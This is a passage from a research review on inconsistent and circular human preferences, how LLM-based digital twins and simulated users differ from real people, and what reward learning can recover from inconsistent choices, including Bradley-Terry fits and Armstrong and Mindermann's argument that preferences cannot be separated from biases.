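Real circles can pass the test even with more answers. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives an example with three equal groups of people. The first group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The second has the reverse circle, and the third ranks A first, B second, and C third. The combined rates are 67% for A over B, 67% for B over C, and 33% for C over A. They add up to 1.67, which passes the test, although two-thirds of the people have circular preferences. The same thing could happen within one person whose preferences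 changed over time.

People with coherent preferences can also fail the test, because the mixture model doesn't allow for mistakes. Suppose someone always ranks A above B above C, but mistakenly chooses C over A 30% of the time and makes no other mistakes. Their rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are 100%, 100% and 30%, which add up to 2.3, above the model's limit of 2.

### Gambles built to produce more circles

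Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their design on a mathematical paradox about which of two random amounts is more likely to be larger. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B always pays $3 million. C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. A pays more than B two-thirds of the time, B pays more than C two-thirds of the time, and C pays more than A five-ninths of the time. A fund manager who wanted only to pick the portfolio more likely to pay more in each pair would have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

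Butler and Pogrebna adapted this idea into ten sets of three gambles, plus a control set resembling those in older experiments on preference reversals. One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered every question twice. On average, 26.5% of their answers to the ten sets were circular, compared with 6% for the control. Picking the likelier winner each time would also produce circles, but most of the students' circles ran in the opposite direction, so the paradox that helped to find the gambles doesn't explain the choices.

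The most extreme set consisted of these gambles, in which each amount has a one-third chance:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

In the first round, 59 of the 100 students chose in a complete circle: Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. If each student had drawn a new ranking at random for each question, the rates of these three choices would add up to at most 2. The chance of a complete circle would be the product of the rates, which is then at most (2/3)³, or 30%. With both rounds combined, the rates added up to 2.09, only slightly above the limit, so the frequency of complete circles is much stronger evidence against random rankings than the sum is.

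Across the ten sets, students gave the same pattern of three answers in both rounds on 366 of 1,000 occasions, and 117 of those repeated patterns were circular. The students who contradicted themselves least between rounds also produced more circles than the others. If most circles came from careless answers, these students would probably have produced fewer.

Birnbaum reanalysed these data with a model that allows for slips. It assumes that each student has a true answer to each of the three questions, that these answers may form a circle, and that each question has its own slip rate. The slip rates are estimated from how often students changed their answers when a question was repeated. Someone who slips 10% of the time will give two different answers to the same question 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). After allowing for slips, Birnbaum estimated that 51% of the students had a true circle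 in the set shown above, and 34% and 38% in two others. The average for circles in that direction was 18% over all eleven sets.

The 51% is the least reliable of these figures, because the model fitted that set badly. The model assumes that true preferences stay the same between rounds, but 33 students switched from the circle in the first round to another pattern in the second, and only 13 switched the other way. Between the rounds, the students had ranked all three gambles, which forced them to produce a coherent order and may have changed some of their later choices.

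Other gambles produce far fewer circles. *Risky decision making* (2016) applied the same kind of model to gambles in which people often overlook that one option is plainly worse than another. Circles could be expected if people noticed the worse option in simple comparisons but missed it in a harder one. Very few participants, if any, turned out to have truly circular preferences. Even the 18% figure comes from gambles that researchers designed to produce circles, so it would be a poor default for a simulated person choosing between meals or paragraphs of text.

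Response times offer another way to separate noise from preference. People answer easy choices faster and more consistently than hard ones, so a faster answer suggests a stronger preference. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) combined response times with choice rates in two existing datasets on gambles. Among the loops of options where this method could establish every preference, 19% were truly circular in one dataset and 14% in the other. The method allows for both mistakes and changing rankings, so its evidence for circular preferences is harder to dismiss than a circle in majority choices. The most common circles resembled Tversky's, with people accepting a series of small trade-offs but rejecting them when the steps were combined.

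### What a learner can infer from a circle

How a value learner should respond depends on which explanation is correct. The advisor has a best meeting place every day, and a learner given her timetable could predict it. A learner that ignored the timetable and gave each place one score would rate all three equally. Someone whose preferences are truly circular has no best option among the three, and an assistant that compared the options two at a time would pick a different winner depending on which pair it compared first.

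A learner can't tell these people apart from one answer to each question. Suppose it sees A over B, B over C, and C over A. A person whose preferences are truly circular, and who slips on 10% of answers, would give these answers 73% of the time. A person who drew one of the advisor's three rankings at random for each question would give them 30% of the time. If the learner initially assigns a 5% probability to the true circle and 95% to the changing rankings, these answers raise the probability of the true circle only to 11%. Five independent rounds with the same circle would raise it to 83%.

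Asking all the questions in one sitting can also help. If the student asked his advisor all three on one Monday, she would never answer in a circle, but someone following Tversky's rule still would. Coherent answers from one sitting would be weaker evidence than circular ones, though, because people may keep their later answers consistent with the first, as they did in the anchoring experiments.

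## Comparisons of simulated people with real ones

If a person's choices depend on the wording of a question and on the other options offered, a faithful simulation of that person should make choices that depend on them too. A fixed scoring rule with random errors can't behave this way, but a large language model might, because it learns from human writing and could pick up human inconsistencies without anyone programming them in. Researchers have tested this by asking people and language models that imitate them the same questions.

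### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model prompted with information about a particular person so that it answers as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset for building such twins. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four sessions, which took an average of 2.4 hours in total. The questions covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and shopping, and included 16 experiments on biases. To create each twin, the researchers put one person's answers into the prompt and had the model answer further questions as that person.

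In the last session, people answered 88 of the questions again, in the same version. Their new answers matched their old ones with an accuracy of 81.7%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The original twins, which hadn't been given the answers to those 88 questions, scored about 72%. Without the repeat test, the whole 28-point gap between the twins' score and perfect accuracy would look like error in the simulation, even though people couldn't fully reproduce their own answers either.

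A twin could score higher than 81.7% by being more consistent than the person it imitates. If someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, at random, two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that copied this behaviour perfectly would also match them 68% of the time, but a twin that always answered yes would match them 80% of the time.

Researchers at Columbia University then ran a much harder test, which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and the researchers preregistered them, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The researchers also tried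 giving the model less information:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, and answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would give higher or lower answers than others. It would be 1 if they did this perfectly and 0 if their answers were unrelated to people's. Twins given all 500 answers had a somewhat higher correlation than twins given only demographic facts, but their accuracy was not higher by a statistically significant margin.

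An average correlation of 0.20 is weak, but the twins' flaws only partly explain it. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data, together with up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. Even 500 answers apparently reveal little about how someone will respond to an unfamiliar question. This would be expected if people construct many of their preferences as they answer, although the questionnaires may also have missed relevant information.

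The twins' answers varied less from person to person than the human answers did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.25 from the real person's answers, but by only 0.18 from the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information. These results suggest that a twin's answers come mostly from the underlying model, so if the model is more consistent than people are, the twin is likely to be too. However, the results don't measure consistency within one person.

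Peng and colleagues call one of the distortions "hyper-rationality". The twins tended to have perfect knowledge where people did not, and their answers more often reflected good quantitative intuition. They also did not show the attraction and compromise effects, in which an extra option changes people's choice between the original two.

People are more likely to end up with an option if they get it by doing nothing. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training text included the classic result. A developer who checks a simulated person against famous experiments could therefore find convincing human biases that disappear in new experiments.

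GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the team also tested others, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the dataset. The highest correlation was 0.23, from the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness of its answers set to zero.

### Biases that twins miss or reverse

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the same dataset to build twins with six other models. They counted in how many of the 16 bias experiments each model reproduced the human sample's results. DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in 11 and the others in between 5 and 7. Gemma 4, also a 2026 model, scored lowest, so newer models are not uniformly better.

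In many of the failures, the models answered more rationally than people do. In one experiment, people estimate the number of African countries after considering a high or low anchor. Three of the models gave the correct number, 54, about 93% of the time or more, so the anchor could rarely affect their answers. In another, people decide whether to accept a vaccine that carries some risk. Typically about 45% refuse, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five of the models. None of the three DeepSeek models showed the framing effect, including the one that did best overall.

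The twins also had inconsistencies of their own, which a learner could mistake for human ones. People often persist with something because they have already paid for it, which economists call the sunk cost fallacy. A perfectly rational twin would ignore the money already spent, but five of the six models showed the effect in reverse. People who judge an activity to be riskier also usually judge it to be less beneficial, but twins built with Qwen 2.5 Max treated riskier activities as more beneficial.

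### Do language models expect people to be rational?

A twin's answers depend partly on what the model has learned about human decisions in general. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles, each made by at least 15 people. They compared the models' predictions with the rule of always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, as a participant would, the correlation was 0.90.

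Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the rule fell to 0.28, lower than the human figure, but the predictions were still not good. A closer analysis of a similar model, GPT-4 Turbo, suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether. Depending on the prompt, the same kind of model could therefore be too orderly or disorderly in ways people are not. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

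Maximising expected value is a much stricter standard than having coherent preferences. Someone who always takes a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000 gives up $10 on average, but may simply dislike risk, and a single ranking can represent that preference. So the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 reflects both human inconsistency and stable human tastes that the models failed to predict.

In another experiment, models had to infer what someone liked from the set of objects they chose. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those that people made from the same choices. People also interpret one another's choices as if they were rational, so a human judge might find an overly rational simulation lifelike. This also means a value learner built on a language model could assume people are rational before it sees any simulated people.

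Those models date from 2024, and more recent results are mixed. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99.2% of the gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure alternative and 2.6% of those with a lower one. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, took 83% and 54%. These models weren't asked to imitate a person, so the results don't show what the models would predict about people. The results do suggest that the default behaviour models fall back on when imitating people has become more orderly.

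Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but frequently give rational answers in tasks about beliefs. If that holds generally, newer models may be getting better at simulating people's tastes while becoming too accurate to simulate their mistakes about facts.

Rigid behaviour can also look different from rational behaviour. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks. In one task, players see ten red and blue boxes, guess the colour of the box that contains a coin, and decide how much to bet. People bet cautiously when the split was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1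 bet about 90% in either case. They earned more than people, but someone who used these models to learn about human caution would conclude that people's caution hardly depends on the odds.

### Simulated users at work

Developers often need a simulated user who can hold a conversation or correct a draft. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested whether such users lead to the right conclusion about a value learner. GPT-4o summarised articles, and a user revised each summary to suit an audience such as young children or busy managers. One version of the learner received the user's last five revisions as examples, another kept a written list of the user's inferred preferences, and a third did not adapt.

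When GPT-4o also played the user, both adaptive versions did better than the non-adaptive one after a single revision, and then stopped improving. With 30 real people, the version that used examples showed no significant improvement. The version with the list improved, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences with little rewording. Gröner and Chiou attributed that improvement to fatigue and other flaws in the experiment, and concluded that adapting to the user had brought no benefit, contrary to what the simulation had suggested.

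They describe the simulated users' styles as "more extreme and more consistent" than people's. When revising summaries for children, GPT-4o produced texts that averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people, and were easier to read. A strong style that never varies is easy to infer from one example. People may also have anchored on the draft, making only the changes needed for it to be acceptable.

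The human data in this study are weak. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, though a looser filter gave similar conclusions. Each summary was also about a different article, so the researchers couldn't test whether someone would revise the same text the same way twice.

A much larger comparison produced a similar result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play airline or shop customers dealing with the same AI agent in 165 tasks. They combined several measures of behaviour, task success and user ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

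The simulated customers were mostly too polite and cooperative. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators also gave more of the relevant details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. The agent completed 64% of the tasks with real customers and up to 78% with simulated ones. An assistant trained with such simulated customers would therefore get little practice with difficult people.

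GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. UserLM-8B, a model built specifically to simulate users, expressed it in only 3.0%, and its messages contained about ten times as many expressions of certainty as people's did. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. When Zhou and colleagues described the observed human behaviour in GPT-5 mini's prompt, some of the model's behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

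These results are more about how people express what they want than about what they want. The researchers gave every customer, human or simulated, a written goal, such as booking a particular flight, so the experiment could not show whether someone's goal would have changed during the conversation.

Simulated people can also be more evenly divided than real ones. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used 78 tasks in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs for websites, apps and similar products. They measured how evenly the choices were spread, with 1 meaning that every design was equally popular. The average was 0.86 for people and 0.93 for simulations with GPT-4.1. There was often a clear favourite among the real people but not among the simulated ones, and the most popular design was the same for both in only 53% of the tasks.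 With GPT-5.2 this rose to 65%, but the researchers found no significant improvement on any of their measures. All three work for UXtweak, a company whose platform runs this kind of test with real people, but their result is still a useful warning that developers can't correct for narrow variation in simulations by assuming it is always there, even though it is common.

### Context effects that work differently

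The clearest evidence that language models are not simply too rational comes from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026). The study gave 12 models a total of 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat, such as a reward after a small success, and others presented it as routine, such as replacing something that had run out. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was presented as a treat.

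People's choices shift in the same direction, and the researchers started from a theory of why. According to the theory, someone who sees a purchase as a treat pays more attention to quality and less to price. If q is quality, p is price, and a and b are the weights on them, the value of a product is

value = a × q − b × p

Suppose the premium jam is 20 points better than the standard jam and costs $4 more. If the shopper gives quality a weight of 1 and price a weight of 6, the premium jam is worth 4 points less overall (20 − 6 × 4), so the shopper buys the standard one. If thinking of jam as a treat lowers the weight on price to 3, the premium jam is worth 8 points more (20 − 3 × 4), and the shopper buys it instead.

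A flat bonus of 12 points for anything premium would produce the same switch without changing either weight. But if the price gap grows to $6, the shopper with the lower weight on price still buys the premium jam (20 − 18 = 2), while the shopper with the flat bonus goes back to the standard one (20 − 36 + 12 = −4). A learner could therefore match every choice at the original prices and still be wrong when prices change.

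Sun and colleagues looked for this difference by varying prices and qualities for ten of the models, with five kinds of cue each. Both weights moved as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Both moved the wrong way in 12%, and only one moved correctly in the rest. All the models tested were less likely to choose an option when its price was higher and more likely when its quality was higher, so their choices were not haphazard. Greater ability did not remove the context effects. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive to context as the smallest, and step-by-step reasoning made two of the four Qwen 3 models more sensitive.

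The comparison with people is indirect, because the researchers relied on a theory and earlier human studies instead of giving people the same questions. The models may also have treated the cues as information about the user. An assistant that learns its user wants a treat has a good reason to suggest the better jam, and Sun and colleagues mention this kind of personalisation as a possible explanation. It might also explain why language models respond strongly to these cues while the Columbia twins ignored decoys, since a decoy changes the comparison between products but gives no information about the shopper.

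### Models' own preferences

If a simulated person's answers stay close to those of the underlying model, the coherence of the model's own preferences matters. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They sampled groups of three from a set of 500 outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles were rarer in larger models and fell below 1% in the largest, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce.

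However, the method hides one kind of inconsistency. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent, even though its choice depended entirely on the order.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the ones they picked, such as answering one of two questions from Quora. They also found that more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. Several models strongly favoured an option because of its position. The researchers estimated this bias separately and removed it from the preference scores.

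More demanding tests make the models look less coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a test with 100 ladders, each with seven outcomes in order. If a model prefers the fifth step to the fourth, it should choose the fifth over an unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses the fourth over that same outcome. The models' choices followed the general direction of the ladders but often violated the order of individual steps. Sampling widely different outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would tend to miss such violations. Tversky needed gambles that differed in small steps for much the same reason.

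The way preferences are measured also matters. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions and used them to predict the models' behaviour in games. Every model took more money for itself than predicted. People are inconsistent in a similar way when they choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Models' preferences have become more coherent on simple comparisons, but they may still change with the method of measurement.

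### Too much order or the wrong kind of disorder?

How the consistency of simulated people compares with that of real ones seems to depend on whether anything changes between one question and the next. When a question is simply repeated, language models are probably too consistent. In the gambling experiments of Liu and colleagues, models that reasoned step by step always gave identical answers when a sample of 1,000 decisions was repeated, even with a setting that allows some randomness. People who answered the same questions twice for the Columbia dataset often changed their answers. The two studies used different questions, so a proper comparison would repeat the same ones to each person and to the model simulating that person.

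When the wording or the options change, the more common problem is that simulated people are inconsistent in different ways from real people. Some human effects are missing, some are reversed, and some have the right direction but respond differently to price. This problem is more serious for training a value learner because it is harder to fix. A developer can correct for too little inconsistency by measuring how often people change their answers and adding random errors at the same rate. But random errors would not make a simulated twin respond to a decoy as a person does, or correct how a simulated shopper responds when the price of a treat rises. A learner trained on their choices might expect inconsistency and still be wrong about which changes to a question affect a real person's choice.

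## What mathematics says a learner recovers from inconsistent choices

A value learner can be wrong about a person because it has too few answers, or because it makes an assumption that more answers would not correct. We can separate these cases mathematically by working out what the learner would infer from unlimited data. One group of results describes the scores a reward model learns when no set of scores fits the person's choices. Another group covers learners that allow for systematic human error, and shows that choices alone don't reveal which choices are errors.

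### When single scores can fit a person

If a person chooses A over B at a rate p, the log-odds of that choice are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). In the Bradley-Terry model they equal A's score minus B's. Adding the log-odds around a circle therefore gives zero, because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

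So scores can fit someone exactly only if their log-odds sum to zero around every circle. If they do, such scores always exist. We can give one option a score of zero and score each of the others by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from that option. All the chains to an option give the same score because every circle sums to zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states this result for any set of options linked by comparisons, provided that no choice rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

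This condition is stricter than having a coherent ranking at every moment. The person who switches between rankings always has a coherent one, but makes each choice in the circle 65% of the time, so the log-odds sum to 1.86.

A developer can check the condition only where the compared pairs form a circle, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. If a dataset has only one pair of answers for each prompt, a flexible enough reward model can match every choice rate in it, no matter how inconsistent the raters would have been on other pairs.

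### What the scores become when they don't fit

Suppose a person chooses A over B 82% of the time, B over C 73%, and C over A 62%. The log-odds are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, which sum to 3. A least-squares fit that weights the three pairs equally divides this excess evenly among them:

| Choice | Log-odds | Part that scores can fit | Circular part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
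| B over C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C over A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The fit gives A a score of 0.5 and both B and C a score of zero. It predicts that the person will choose A over C 62% of the time, but they choose C over A 62% of the time. It also predicts an even split between B and C, although the person chooses B 73% of the time. Maximum likelihood, which a developer would normally use instead of least squares, gives similar scores of 0.41 for A, 0.03 for B and zero for C, and predicts A over C 60% of the time. More answers would make these numbers more precise but would not correct the wrong predictions.

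The scores also depend on how often the data include each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the observed choice rates, with each pair weighted by its frequency. If some scores fit perfectly, the weights don't matter, because the same scores are best for every pair. If none do, the weights decide which pairs the model gets wrong. These are the least-squares scores for the same person under three sets of questions:

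| Questions | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs equally often | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C four times as often as each other pair | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A and B a quarter as often as each other pair | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each option comes first in one row, although the person's behaviour is the same in all three. Someone reading any one row would see a clear favourite. A learner that chooses its own questions could therefore affect which option it ranks first.

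### How large the circular part is in real data

The invented person is an extreme case, since the circular part accounts for 86% of their squared log-odds. Xing measured the same share in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The circular share was 4.2%. In simulations of voters who followed the best-fitting scores, random error alone produced an average share of 2.5% and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

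Single scores fit these votes closely but not exactly. The evidence against an exact fit weakens when ties count as half a win for each model. Because the votes come from many people with many different prompts, they don't show that any individual was inconsistent. A small average misfit is more reassuring for a leaderboard of language models than for an assistant that serves one person, because that person's circular preferences might disappear when a developer pools their choices with everyone else's.

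### Coherent values with uneven attention

A nonzero sum around a circle doesn't prove that someone's values are circular. In Xing's model, a rater has a coherent set of values but limited attention:

log-odds = default + attention × true difference in value

The default covers tendencies unrelated to value, such as picking the first answer or the one in a familiar format. Attention can vary between pairs because some differences are easier to notice than others.

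Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C. A rater chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, because the difference between B and C is the easiest to see. When all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average share of wins, so it ranks B (64%) above A (60%). A learner can therefore get the ranking wrong even when the majority of choices is right for every pair.

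If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the problem disappears, because the true values are only multiplied by a constant. A default can also do harm without creating circles. Suppose raters add a fixed bonus to any answer in a familiar format. The bonus becomes part of the answer's score, the sums remain zero, and the model fits perfectly, but its scores combine quality and formatting.

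Xing also proves that choice rates can't separate the three parts of the formula. An attention of 0.5 with a true difference of 2 and an attention of 2 with a true difference of 0.5 both give log-odds of 1, or a 73% choice rate. If the defaults can take any value, they can make any true values fit the data. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that raters rarely notice.

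Measurements such as response times can supplement choices. Xing analysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose the bar closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar looked closer but almost nothing about the size of the difference. Their response times varied with that difference, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Because the task tested eyesight, it is still uncertain how well response times would separate hidden flaws from small differences in AI answers.

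### Two wordings in one dataset

A single score can misrepresent people even when there are only two options, so that preferences can't form a circle. In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the certain option when the question described lives saved, and 22% did when it described deaths. A developer might combine answers to the two wordings without recording which was which. If the wordings are equally common, 47% of the answers favor the certain option, and the reward model learns a slight preference for the gamble. If 90% of the questions describe lives saved, 67% of the answers favor the certain option, and the model learns a clear preference for it. The majority switches from the gamble to the certain option when the share of questions describing lives saved passes 56%.

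The scores match the combined rate exactly, so the fit looks good even though the prediction is 25 points too low for one wording and 25 points too high for the other. Ten thousand answers would estimate the 47% to within about a percentage point, and a test on new questions with the same mix of wordings would confirm it. The error would appear only if the mix changed, for example because a new version of the product described options differently.

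If the data include the wording, a reward model that reads text can learn both rates. Without the wording, the developer can't tell two opposed groups of answers from a single group that is almost evenly divided. Raters who disagree pose a similar problem. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs can't reveal the mix of their preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

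### Seeing more distinctions

A richer representation lets a reward model respond to more distinctions between answers, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that this solves only part of the problem. The paper splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts, one from treating different answers as the same and one from circular preferences among the answers it can tell apart.

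In one example, people choose answer 1 over answer 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, each two-thirds of the time. A crude model can't distinguish answers 1 and 3, so it must give them the same score. Together, those two answers win half of their comparisons with answer 2, so the model gives all three the same score. A richer model can distinguish all three, but the preferences form a symmetrical cycle, so its best-fitting scores are also equal. Both models predict 50% where the true rate is 67%, though the richer model's error comes from the cycle rather than from an inability to distinguish the answers.

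In the disease problem, by contrast, telling the two wordings apart does remove the error, because no one in the data chooses between an option from one wording and an option from the other.

Dong and colleagues tested their account on simulated choices, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot answers. As they made the representation richer, the error from merging answers fell and the error from circles rose, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness. This doesn't mean that distinctions are harmful in themselves, because a richer model can always reproduce a cruder model's scores. If both were fitted perfectly to the same data with no other restrictions, the richer one could not do worse.

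### Comparisons that are coherent by construction

Pukdee and colleagues show that single scores are guaranteed to fit the comparisons when the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two separate sources. For example, suppose a developer labels every answer from a strong model as better than every answer from a weak one. The strong model writes answer A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the weak model writes A 10% of the time and B 20%. A then beats B in 6% of all comparisons (0.3 × 0.2) and loses to it in 2% (0.2 × 0.1), so A wins 75% of the comparisons between the two.

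Each answer's score is the logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing it divided by the weak model's, which is ln 3 for A and ln 1 for B. Since each score depends only on that answer's own two probabilities, the log-odds sum to zero around every circle. A perfect fit to such data is evidence about how the developer produced the pairs, and it would occur even if real people had strongly circular preferences among the same answers.

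### What people want and how they go wrong

Many human errors are systematic rather than random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. This behaviour would fit either a student who underestimated the work, which is what people usually conclude, or one who wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work.

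*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this ambiguity in general. It models a person as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

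Consider someone who always takes the certain option when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths. At least five explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How they choose | What an assistant should pick for them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The certain option | The wording about deaths misleads them | The certain option |
| The gamble | The wording about lives saved misleads them | The gamble |
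| Whatever they choose under each wording | They always choose correctly | It depends on the wording |
| The opposite of whatever they choose | They always choose wrongly | The option they would reject |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed habit | Either |

All five predict the same choices. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result to show that whatever a learner does on the person's behalf is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the evidence.

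Economists who estimate preferences from behaviour face the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that we can always fit the behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This amounts to the third explanation in the table. Knowing the planner helps a great deal, but *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that a family of rewards still produces the same behaviour. This ambiguity is milder because all the rewards in the family recommend the same actions in the environment where the learner observed the person.

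### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't work out a person's preferences from inconsistent choices by taking the simplest explanation that fits, though scientists often choose between theories that way when they fit equally well. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their proof starts with the simplest planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour. A short additional program can apply the planner to the reward to produce the behaviour. Another short program can turn that behaviour into the third explanation in the table. It gives a reward of 1 to everything the person does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the action with the highest reward. The fourth and fifth explanations need similarly short programs. So each of these three explanations is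 at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

The true explanation can also be reversed by adding only a few symbols to the program, so the reversed version is nearly as simple. If someone tries to maximise a reward, we can put a minus sign in front of it and say that they are trying to minimise the result, which predicts the same choices. An assistant that believed this and tried to help would maximise the negated reward, and so do as much harm as possible.

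The proof assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. A language could be designed in which the true explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the same problem remains under measures that count a program's running time as well as its length.

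Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the strange ones. They argue that a sensible explanation must specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an arbitrary number might affect the price of chocolate more than that of wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for separating wants from errors. A later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, sums up the idea by saying that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behaviour does.

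### Replies to the argument

A referee for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2018, called the assumption about complexity strong and unjustified, but Armstrong and Mindermann's reply later persuaded the referee. The referee also noted that "slightly longer" could hide a large constant. The size of that constant matters because a standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. If the strange explanations need ten more bits than the sensible one, each is about 1,000 times less probable, and if they need 100 more, a learner could safely ignore them.

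So the argument depends on whether the sensible explanation is the shortest. It could be very complex and still be the shortest if human brains contain something like goals and mental shortcuts, and no shorter program reproduces what people do. The long search for a simple method doesn't rule this out, because a shortest program may exist even if no one can find it. But the shortest description of a brain may not divide neatly into wants and errors.

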